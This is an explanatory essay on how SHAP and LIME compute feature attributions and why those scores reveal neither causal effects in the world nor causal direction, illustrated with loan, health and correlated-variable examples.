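# Why SHAP and LIME do not reveal causal structure or causal direction

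## Feature attributions and causal graphs: the basic ideas

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Given one prediction, such as a bank's estimate that a loan applicant will repay, each method assigns numbers to the model's inputs. Each number, called a *feature attribution*, is meant to measure how much an input contributed to the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

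SHAP and LIME are now in common use. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey with 118 respondents, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method and 64% used SHAP. In the review *Explainable AI in healthcare*, about 21 of 36 medical studies used SHAP and about 11 used LIME. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight of 15 specialists in language software said they had used SHAP and seven said they had used LIME, but only four said their explanation methods met their goals.

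Scientists also use the scores, and their hypotheses are usually about what affects what. A literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods for scientific discovery, 39 of which used SHAP. The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reports that many regard SHAP as the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions, but it cautions that the scores capture a model's associations and not necessarily causes. To judge that caution, we need to know exactly what SHAP and LIME compute and what a causal claim asserts.

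### A model, its output and its target

A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of input features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x). For example, a loan model might use the applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job as features. Its *output* is a predicted chance of repayment. Its *target* is the real-world outcome the bank wants to predict, which is whether the borrower repays. Lending is a natural example because research on explaining credit-scoring models mostly studies SHAP and LIME, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

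The bank fits f to records of past loans by choosing a function whose outputs match what past borrowers did. A feature is useful to the model if it improves the prediction, whether or not it causes repayment.

### SHAP

SHAP's calculation comes from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for an individual applicant and its average prediction.

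The game assigns a payoff v(S) to every possible team, or subset, S of the features. This payoff is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the other features vary as they do in the data. Marginal SHAP draws the other features from their overall distribution, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the features in S. The payoff v(∅) is the average prediction, and the payoff for the full set of features is the model's prediction for the applicant, f(x).

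Suppose the model has only two yes-or-no inputs, a steady job and low debt. It outputs 90% for applicants who have both and 50% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job, half have low debt, and the two are independent, so the average output is 60%. SHAP explains the 90% for an applicant who has both by tracking how the expected output changes as each feature is revealed. If the job is revealed first, the expected output rises from 60% to 70%, and revealing the low debt then raises it to 90%. In the opposite order, the debt adds 10 points and the job adds 20. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages over them and gives each feature 15 points.

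With d features there are d! orders, and averaging over all of them gives the Shapley formula for feature i:

φᵢ = Σ over subsets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The term in parentheses is what feature i adds to the set S. The factor before it is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In any single order, adding the features one at a time takes the value from v(∅) to f(x), so their contributions sum to f(x) − v(∅). The average over all orders has the same sum, so the scores in every SHAP chart add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the example, 15 + 15 = 90 − 60.

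Lundberg and Lee defend the formula with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature a score and add up the scores, they show that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the sum must match the model's output; a missing feature must score zero; and if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. Once v is given, the theorem is a strong reason to prefer this division of credit over others. But its conditions concern only f and the subsets, not which features affect which others.

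For a linear model the whole sum collapses. Let f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with independent features. A feature inside S then adds wⱼxⱼ to v(S), and a feature outside S adds wⱼ times its mean, E(Xⱼ). Moving feature i into the team therefore changes the payoff by wᵢxᵢ − wᵢE(Xᵢ), whichever features are already there. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to one, so averaging changes nothing:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E(Xᵢ))

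The score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Say the bank's model computes the chance of repayment, in per cent, as 70 + 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt + 1 × years in job, with money in thousands. (So crude a formula would pass 100 for a rich enough applicant, but it will do here.)

| Feature | Coefficient | Average applicant | This applicant | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
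| Income | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | −4 |
| Debt | −0.5 | 20 | 30 | −5 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The average prediction is 70 + 20 − 10 + 5 = 85, and this applicant's prediction is 70 + 16 − 15 + 7 = 78. The scores sum to the difference, −7. Lundberg and Lee give the starting value for the linear case as the intercept b, here 70, but the scores add up to the applicant's prediction only if the starting value is the average prediction, 85.

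An applicant whose debt was exactly 20, the mean, would get a debt score of zero, however large the coefficient. This is correct because SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and a value equal to its mean contributes nothing to that difference. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends this result, which may look odd, on the same ground.

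Real models are rarely so simple. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so thirty features have more than a billion subsets. The software therefore estimates the sum from a sample of subsets or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, especially decision trees.

### LIME

LIME relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks nearly straight close up. It queries the model as a black box and fits a simple model to the outputs for inputs near one case. For the loan applicant, it works as follows.

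1. Generate a few thousand artificial applicants by varying the inputs.
2. Feed each of them to the model and record its output.
3. Weight each artificial applicant z by closeness to the real one, x. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g with at most K features, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible.
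5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

In the paper's first example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. The doctor sees a short list showing that sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

LIME's steps are easy to follow on text, because it varies a text by deleting words. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a YouTube comment that invites readers to visit the writer's channel. A model rates the comment as spam with probability 0.99. In the variations he prints, the probability stays at 0.99 when they keep the word "channel!" and drops to 0.17 when it is deleted. A variation missing one of the seven words gets weight 0.86, and one missing three gets 0.57. LIME's fitted model gives "channel!" a coefficient of about 6.2 and the other words it lists zero.

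Tables of numbers are harder to handle. The standard software draws each feature separately from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread. This ignores correlations between features, so it can produce applicants who could hardly exist. The artificial cases also cluster around the middle of the training data instead of around the applicant. The Python version sets the kernel width, σ, to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. In his chapter, Molnar finds no good justification for this choice and shows, in an example with a single feature, that changing the width can turn a positive slope into a negative one.

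When LIME can use every feature in the linear loan model, it recovers the model's coefficients, which are 0.4, −0.5 and 1 for every applicant. SHAP gave −4, −5 and +2 for the applicant in the example. The numbers differ because a LIME coefficient is a slope, in points of output per unit of input, while a SHAP score is an amount of output measured from the average. Some LIME charts show the slope multiplied by the feature's value, which gives a third set of numbers.

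SHAP and LIME are still closely related. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's linear explanations are also sums of one number per feature, but LIME weights its artificial cases by rule of thumb. The same kind of regression returns Shapley values if the artificial cases switch features on and off and a case with s of the d features switched on gets the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)). Here C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, uses this regression.

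### From single cases to importance charts

Both methods explain one prediction at a time. To describe a model as a whole, analysts usually compute SHAP scores for many cases and average the sizes of the scores, ignoring plus and minus:

importance of feature i = average of |φᵢ| over the cases

To summarize a feature's scores across many cases, analysts average their absolute values. In the linear model, the signed scores average to exactly zero over the whole population, because applicants above the mean cancel those below it. The familiar "feature importance" plot is a bar chart of the absolute averages, with the longest bar first. A beeswarm plot keeps more detail by showing one dot per case in each feature's row. In the review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP, and these two charts were the most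 common, typically with 20 features ranked from top to bottom. The LIME paper instead proposed showing a few well-chosen cases with their explanations.

The algorithms produce such a ranking using only a model, some cases and a way of generating artificial inputs, so the top feature is not necessarily the main cause of the outcome, though readers may take it to be. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from a causal effect, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature. They write that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that users of the methods rarely state those assumptions. Causal graphs provide a way to state them.

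### Causal graphs

A *causal graph* has a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Behind the picture stand *structural equations*, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that covers everything left out. For a thermometer on a wall the equation is

reading := room temperature + error

The sign := marks a one-way assignment, here from the room temperature to the thermometer reading. Pressing a thumb on the thermometer's bulb changes the reading but does not warm the room, even though the equation can be solved algebraically for the room temperature.

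Larger graphs are made up of a few small patterns. In a *chain*, one variable affects another through a third. Rain wets the road, and a wet road makes cars skid:

rain → wet road → skidding

The wet road is a *mediator*. Rain and skidding are associated, but if wetness is the only link between them, the association disappears among days when the road was equally wet.

A *confounder* is a common cause. Falling air pressure lowers the needle of a barometer and also brings storms:

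barometer ← air pressure → storm

A barometer is an excellent predictor of storms but has no effect on them. Among days with the same air pressure, its reading no longer helps predict storms.

A *collider* is a common effect, and here the rule turns round. A car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty:

flat battery → car will not start ← empty tank

An empty tank and a dead battery may be unrelated across all cars. Among cars that will not start, they are associated, because a driver who finds petrol in the tank has reason to suspect the battery. Failure to start is a collider, a common effect of both faults, and holding a collider fixed creates an association where there was none. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable can therefore increase bias.

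### Seeing and setting

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did the most to develop this framework, introduced a notation for acting on a system rather than observing it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with X := x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X.

As an example of confounding, let X be whether a borrower has enrolled in automatic payments, Y whether the borrower repays, and Z whether the borrower has a steady job. A steady job makes both enrolment and repayment more likely. Half of all borrowers have one, and 80% of them enrol, compared with 20% of the rest. The chance of repayment is 70% for borrowers with neither a steady job nor automatic payments. A steady job adds 20 percentage points, and automatic payments add 5.

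Among the borrowers who chose to enrol, eight in ten have steady jobs, so their repayment rate is 75 + 0.8 × 20 = 91%. Among those who did not enrol, only two in ten have steady jobs, so the rate is 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74%. The gap is 17 points. If the bank enrolled everybody, half the borrowers would still have steady jobs, because enrolment does not change who has one, and the rate would be 75 + 0.5 × 20 = 85%. If the bank enrolled nobody, it would be 80%. Setting X therefore raises the repayment rate by 5 points, and the other 12 points of the observed gap come from the difference in steady employment between the two groups.

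In symbols the two quantities differ in a single factor:

seeing: E(Y | X = x) = Σ over z of E(Y | x, z) P(z | x)

setting: E(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ over z of E(Y | x, z) P(z)

Observing X = x changes what one should believe about Z, so the average uses the distribution of Z given x, whereas setting X = x leaves the distribution of Z unchanged. Janzing and colleagues consider three features that share a hidden common cause. To find the effect of setting the first feature, they average over the joint distribution of the other two in the whole population. The intervention removes the dependence between the first feature and the other two but preserves the dependence between those two. The hidden cause does not need to be measured, because those two features block its other paths to the outcome.

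The second formula gives the effect of X only because Z is a confounder. If Z were instead a result of automatic payments, such as a record without late fees, holding it fixed would remove part of the effect the bank wants to measure. Choosing between the formulas requires the causal graph, because the repayment data alone cannot settle which one is right.

If a model trained to predict repayment from enrolment alone fitted the data well, it would output 91% for an enrolled borrower and 74% for one who is not enrolled. Its average output would be 82.5%, so SHAP would give enrolment a score of +8.5 percentage points for the enrolled borrower. Enrolling everyone would raise the repayment rate from 82.5% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 points.

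## Causes of the model's output and causes in the world

The best objection to the view that SHAP does not reveal causes is that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output. A method that measures how the output responds to the inputs therefore measures causal effects. In this sense, the enrolment model's score of +8.5 points is a correct causal claim, because changing the enrolment entry changes the model's output.

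The objection is right about the program. But someone looking at a SHAP chart may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Does changing an input change the program's output?
2. Does changing a feature in the world change the target?
3. Do the features affect one another?

A programmer can find out whether an input affects the model's output by changing the input and running the model again. This test doesn't show whether automatic payments help people repay, or whether a steady job leads people to enrol in them, because these facts about borrowers don't depend on the model.

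### Causes as handles

*Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out an account of causation that covers all three questions. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A barometer's needle does not cause storms by this test, because turning it by hand does not bring one.

Woodward gives four conditions that a change to X must meet to count as an intervention. A bank testing whether automatic payments help people repay could violate any of them.

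- The intervention alone must fix X. If the bank merely offered enrolment, borrowers with steady jobs would still take it up more often.
- The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If staff enrolled people by telephone and mentioned the due date, the reminder itself might raise repayment. Woodward's example is a placebo effect, in which patients recover because someone treated them, although the drug does nothing.
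- The intervention must not have a cause that also affects Y by another route. Staff who enrolled only people with steady jobs would break this condition.
- The intervention must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y. The bank could not cut the same borrowers' interest rates in the same month.

A lottery that enrols half the borrowers and bars the rest comes close to meeting all four.

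Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to something simpler, since an intervention on X is itself a cause of X. Critics call such accounts circular for this reason, but a researcher can recognize an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y, which is why experiments are informative. The intervention also does not have to be one that anyone can carry out. We can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides because we can use physics to work out how the tides would differ if that gravity were weaker. Similarly, a loan applicant's age can have effects even though nobody can make the applicant ten years younger. A clerk who types in a lower age changes only the recorded age.

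The bank's formula, 70 + 0.4 × income − 0.5 × debt + 1 × years in job, illustrates the difference between the three questions. A clerk who adds 10 to the income field and changes nothing else raises the output by 4 points. If the applicant actually gets a raise of 10 and uses some of it to pay off 5 of debt, two fields change when she applies again, and the output rises by 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points. We can't determine from the formula whether she has become more likely to repay. People with high incomes may have repaid more often in the past because they came from wealthy families that helped them, in which case a raise might have little effect on repayment.

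Woodward distinguishes a *direct* cause, which changes Y while everything else stays fixed, from a *total* cause, which changes Y once all its consequences have followed. The clerk's 4 points are a direct effect of income on the output, and the applicant's 6.5 points are a total effect. If the applicant borrowed another 8 because of her raise, the output would gain 4 points from income and lose 4 from debt, so the total effect would be zero even though the direct effect would still be 4 points.

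### The causal case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues turn the objection into a precise argument. They give each feature two nodes in the causal graph, one for the true feature and one for the value fed to the program:

actual income → income field → output

actual debt → debt field → output

A model's input field normally matches the fact it records, but someone can change the field without changing the fact. The actual features may affect one another, share hidden causes or be effects of the target, whereas the input fields do not affect one another and they alone determine the model's output.

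Suppose someone sets the fields in a set S to the values x_S. This cuts the arrows that run into those fields from the actual features. The other fields still carry the values of real applicants, so they keep their usual joint distribution, and setting the fields in S does not alter it. The expected output is therefore

E(output | do(X_S = x_S)) = E( f(x_S, X_rest) )

where X_rest, the inputs outside S, follows its overall distribution. The right-hand side is the payoff v(S) in marginal SHAP. The derivation uses only one causal fact, that the inputs cause the output, and so the analyst can stay neutral about the causal relations among the actual features.

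Conditional SHAP uses a different payoff, and Janzing and colleagues show the consequence with a very small example. A program has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the case (1, 1), the payoffs are:

| Inputs kept | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
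| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the second input is kept and the first is not. If the second input is 1, the first must also be 1, so the conditional payoff is 1. Setting the second input to 1 and drawing the first from its overall distribution instead gives an average of 1/2.

Each input's score is the average of what it adds in the two orders. Under conditional SHAP, each input adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 1/4, and half the credit goes to an input that the program ignores. Under marginal SHAP, the input that the program uses adds 1/2 in either order and gets 1/2, while the ignored input adds nothing and gets 0.

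This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees a value of zero to a player who adds nothing to any team. The guarantee applies to the payoff v, not the program f, and under the conditional payoff the second input adds something when it comes first.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their code approximated these by treating the features as independent, which yields the marginal version. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues reversed this common view, arguing that the marginal version was already correct and that the error was in the definition. Their experiments add less support. They compared both versions on linear models, including 1,000 runs with features from smartphone sensors, and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct score. Marginal SHAP came much closer,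 but it equals that product for any linear model, whether or not the features are correlated, so the experiments measure only how far conditional SHAP departs from the score they had chosen as correct.

Even as a measure of what changes the program's output, a marginal SHAP score is an average of several effects, not the effect of one particular change. Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as the change in the prediction if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. This is exact for a linear model. In the earlier example with a steady job and low debt, however, replacing the applicant's job entry with a random one would lower the expected output by 20 points, but her job's SHAP score was 15, the average of those 20 points and the 10 points that the job adds when the debt entry is also random. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar,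 Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into its score.

With that qualification, the causal reading of marginal SHAP is sound. Janzing and colleagues limit it in a footnote, where they specify that Y in their argument is the system's output and not a property of the external world.

### The case for conditional SHAP

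Defenders of conditional SHAP think that an input the model ignores can deserve a nonzero score. Suppose a bank removes race from its model's inputs but keeps the applicant's neighbourhood, which in a segregated city can reveal race. Changing an applicant's recorded race would then have no effect on the model's output. But the outputs may still correlate strongly with race, and an auditor would want to know this. Kumar and colleagues connect conditional SHAP with the view that a feature's influence includes the information that other features carry about it.

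In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal SHAP gave zero attribution to body mass index, which the model did not use. Conditional SHAP gave it some attribution and reduced that of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use conditional SHAP to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though they add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies for such a feature.

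The other argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP can feed the program impossible inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a program that takes a person's age and whether the person has a driver's licence. Mixing values from different people produces licensed drivers who are too young to drive. Kumar and colleagues imagine a program with features X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁ × X₂. If X₁ and X₂ keep their values while X₃ varies freely, nearly every artificial case violates that equation. The training data contains nothing like these cases, so the program's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the scores. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that marginal SHAP can be undefined when its averages include impossible combinations.

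Someone can mislead an auditor by exploiting the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on these artificial ones. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Rozenfeld still prefers marginal SHAP and regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce. Conditional SHAP, he argues, has a flaw of principle. For a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional score of the first feature is

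φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the program doesn't use the first feature, β₁ is zero, but that feature's score is still ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, conditional SHAP equals the average of two scores from Shapley variants that take a causal graph. In one graph the first feature affects the second, and in the other the second affects the first. In the example with two equal inputs, the first input receives the whole 1/2 under one graph and the second receives it under the other, so the average is 1/4 each. He concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation.

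That conclusion follows only if someone reads the score as a causal effect. An auditor who reads it as the change in the expected output on learning a feature's value does not need to assume causation in either direction.

### A dilemma over correlated features

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a catch-22. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which can involve a separate distribution for each of the 2^d subsets of d features. It also requires deciding which features count as players, and that decision changes the scores.

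In the program that uses a steady job and low debt, each feature scored 15 points. Suppose the bank also stores the debt entry in a second column, so the two always match, and an analyst includes both in the explanation. The job comes before both debt columns in one third of the orders, where it adds 10 points, and after at least one of them in the other two thirds, where it adds 20. Its conditional score rises to 16.7, while the debt columns get 6.7 each, or 13.3 together. The program's output is the same for every real applicant, but the job now appears more important than the debt. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of one program could produce different scores for this reason.

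Marginal SHAP has the opposite problem. For the two inputs that are always equal, a program that returns the first input, one that returns the second, and one that returns their average all give the same output in every case that can occur. For the case (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives the inputs 1/2 and 0 in the first program, 0 and 1/2 in the second, and 1/4 each in the third. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 each for all three. The programs differ only on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never arise. A programmer checking the code has reason to care about that difference, but a scientist who wants to know what the data contain does not, nor does an applicant whose two entries always match.

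### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues respond that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal SHAP for explanations "true to the model" and conditional SHAP for explanations "true to the data", and they present an experiment for each.

They trained a logistic regression on loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP scores, set up to ten features to their average values in ranked order, one after another, and recorded the model's predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one, which sometimes gave high ranks to features that had little effect on the output.

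They describe this as help for applicants who want a loan, but the experiment changed only numbers in a program and did not test whether anyone became less likely to default. In a thesis of collected papers, Freiesleben and co-authors argue that advice to rejected applicants should help them improve their qualifications rather than game the predictor. Marginal SHAP cannot distinguish the two, because an honest change and a false entry have the same effect on the output. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticizes Chen and colleagues for recommending that explanations be true to the model in most applications, arguing that this rests on a value judgement that puts the model at the centre whatever the context.

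Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes caused it. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Rankings by marginal and conditional SHAP both recovered more of the 40 genes than chance. Conditional SHAP recovered more than marginal SHAP, probably because it also gives credit to genes correlated with the one the lasso kept, and the true cause may be among them.

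The advantage of conditional SHAP depended on the type of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP had done with the lasso. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

An explanation that is "true to the data" also need not identify causes. Chen and colleagues built their simulation so that genes affect the response, the response does not affect genes, and no outside factor affects both. In real patients, a gene can be correlated with drug response because it affects the response, because the response affects it, or because an outside factor affects both, and conditional SHAP would give the gene credit in every case. The experiment supports using conditional SHAP to list candidate genes, but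 laboratory tests would still be needed to determine which ones affect the response.

### What each version can answer

| Question | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output respond when someone changes an input? | Yes, averaged over many changes | No; an ignored input can get a score |
| How does the expected output change when someone learns a feature's value? | No | Yes, averaged over what else is known |
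| Does changing a feature in the world change the target? | No | No |
| Do the features affect one another? | No | No |

LIME belongs with marginal SHAP here, because its slopes describe how the program responds to changed inputs near one case.

The last two rows of the table follow from the inputs to the calculation. Both versions of SHAP use only the program f and the distribution of the features. If two features are always equal, the first may determine the second, the second may determine the first, or something else may determine both. The distribution is the same in all three cases, so the scores are too. The calculation also does not use the target, so if every borrower stopped repaying tomorrow while their features stayed the same, the scores for the existing program would not change.

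An effect on the output matches an effect on the target only if f also describes how the target would respond to interventions on the features. A good fit to past records does not establish this, as the enrolment model showed. Even if f met that condition, marginal SHAP would count only direct effects, like the clerk's 4 points, and would omit a raise's effect on debt. *CAS* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. SHAP and LIME explain f(x) − f_base, the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction. A person planning to act wants E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x], the expected difference in the target between two courses of action for people with features x. This second quantity is defined only once the analyst has specified the actions, and the analyst can estimate it from the data only under further assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the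 target.

### The debate in 2026

Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common packages use marginal SHAP, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for decision trees, do so by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional SHAP standard and leaves out the marginal version. A chart labelled "SHAP" may therefore show either, so Sarpong and Commey want every paper to name the version it computes.

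Recent papers are more explicit about whether they study the model or the world. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) treats the inputs as causes with no causes of their own and makes no claim about real-world mechanisms. *FADO* (2026) estimates how an outcome would change on average under an intervention on a feature, because scientists often want to explain nature rather than a particular model.

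In *Position*, Karimi (2026) tries to unite both aims by arguing that all explanation of AI is causal. He sorts the field into six questions: two about what produced the data, two about how the model works, and two about why it made a decision and what would have changed it. He places SHAP and LIME among the methods for explaining how the model works. He then offers two theorems about the true structural causal model, the full set of equations and noise distributions behind the data. Under assumptions that include no unmeasured confounders, this causal model is enough to answer all six questions. A causal model that differs from it in even one equation will give a wrong answer to at least one of them.

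The second theorem is weaker than it looks, because Karimi assumes that the six questions are enough to distinguish any two different causal models, which is nearly the theorem's conclusion. He presents the theorems as an ideal to approximate and accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases.

He also confuses the model's output with the target in his proof. He argues that explaining how a model turns inputs into outputs requires causal knowledge, because there may be hidden confounding or reversed causation, in which Y causes X. These dangers are real if Y is the target, since a disease, for example, can cause the symptoms that a model takes as inputs. If Y is the model's output, such as a diagnosis, it can't cause those symptoms. Anyone who can run the model can also set its inputs and see what happens, as Janzing and colleagues showed.

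## Why attributions do not show which way a cause runs

A diagnostic model predicts disease from symptoms, which is the reverse of the causal direction. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates patients whose measured blood glucose is 40 units higher if they have diabetes. When a model predicts diabetes in these patients, high glucose gets a positive Shapley value, which correctly reflects that patients with high readings are more likely to have diabetes. A cause of diabetes could get the same value, but in this simulation diabetes raises glucose, so lowering a patient's glucose would not remove the diabetes.

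The argument that this problem is general has two premises:

1. SHAP and LIME compute their scores from a fitted model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Different causal graphs can produce the same data, and a learning algorithm fits the same model to the same data.

If two causal graphs produce the same data, the SHAP and LIME scores are the same whichever graph is true, so nobody can infer the graph from the scores.

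The first premise follows from the definitions of SHAP and LIME, since neither method takes a causal graph as input. Martin and Haufe point out that the model also comes from the data.

### Three causal graphs and one score

Suppose researchers measure how much people exercise, X, and how cheerful they are, Y. They put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and find that the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. (In real life it would be much lower.) Exercise may make people cheerful, cheerful people may exercise more, or some third thing, such as free time, may lead to both. With U, V and W as independent noise terms, each standard normal, the structural equations could be any of these:

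(a) X causes Y: X := U, Y := 0.8X + 0.6V

(b) Y causes X: Y := V, X := 0.8Y + 0.6U

(c) Z causes both: Z := W, X := √0.8 Z + √0.2 U, Y := √0.8 Z + √0.2 V

In (a), the variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and its correlation with X is 0.8. The same calculation applies to (b) with X and Y swapped. In (c), each variance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the correlation is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. The means, variances and correlation determine a joint normal distribution of two variables, so all three sets of equations produce the same distribution of X and Y, and more survey data would not help to tell them apart.

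In all three cases the best prediction of Y from X is 0.8x. This is a linear model, so the SHAP score for someone with x = 2 is 0.8 × (2 − 0) = 1.6. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree here because there is only one feature. LIME's slope is also 0.8 in all three cases.

The intervention do(X = 2) has different results in the three cases. In (a), Y becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6V and has a mean of 1.6. In (b), Y is still V and has a mean of 0, because making people exercise does not change what makes them cheerful. In (c), Y still depends only on Z and V, and its mean is also 0.

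| Causal graph | SHAP score at x = 2 | Mean of Y after do(X = 2) | Mean of X after do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) X → Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (b) Y → X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (c) X ← Z → Y | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who reads the SHAP score as the effect of exercise will be right in (a) and wrong in (b) and (c), and cannot tell from the score which case holds.

Training a second model to predict X from Y and comparing the scores does not reveal the direction. The best prediction of X is 0.8y, so a person with y = 2 gets a score of 1.6, the same score that a person with x = 2 gets from the first model. A more powerful model would not change this, because 0.8x is already the best possible prediction from X. Even neural networks designed to represent causal models face this limit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes that such networks can express a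 very wide range of mechanisms, but that many mechanisms fit the same observations equally well.

### A list has no place for an arrow

The example concerns the arrow between a feature and the target. For arrows between features the obstacle is simpler, because the explanation gives scores only for single features, not for the pairs that arrows connect. The bank's applicant got one SHAP score each for income, debt and years in the job. In a causal graph of these three features, each of the three pairs can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. That makes 27 combinations, or 25 without the two in which the arrows form a loop. The three scores do not pick out any of the 25.

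Ranking features by their attribution scores does not show which feature causes which. In *Triangulating evidence for cardiometabolic Index*, an index that combines blood fats and body measurements came third of seven features in a SHAP ranking for high cardiovascular risk. The study warns that the ranking is "not causal ordering", so third place does not mean that the index comes after the first two features in a chain of causes. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with brain haemorrhage, presents SHAP charts but uses a separate causal graph to show the pathways its researchers hypothesize.

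SHAP software can also compute an *interaction value* for each pair of features. This value cannot show a direction, because the value for income with debt equals the value for debt with income. It measures how much the model's response to one input depends on the other, rather than whether one affects the other in the world. The program that uses a steady job and low debt has a strong interaction, although the two features are independent among applicants. Under marginal SHAP, the bank's linear formula has no interactions, although an applicant who gets a raise may use it to pay off debt.

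### The flagpole and its shadow

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in the twentieth century, when influential accounts treated an explanation as a derivation from physical laws and background conditions. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) repeats a well-known counterexample. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, even though one can calculate either from the other. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, for example, the two are equal. Similarly, a pendulum's length explains how long each swing takes, and not the reverse, although the formula works in both directions.

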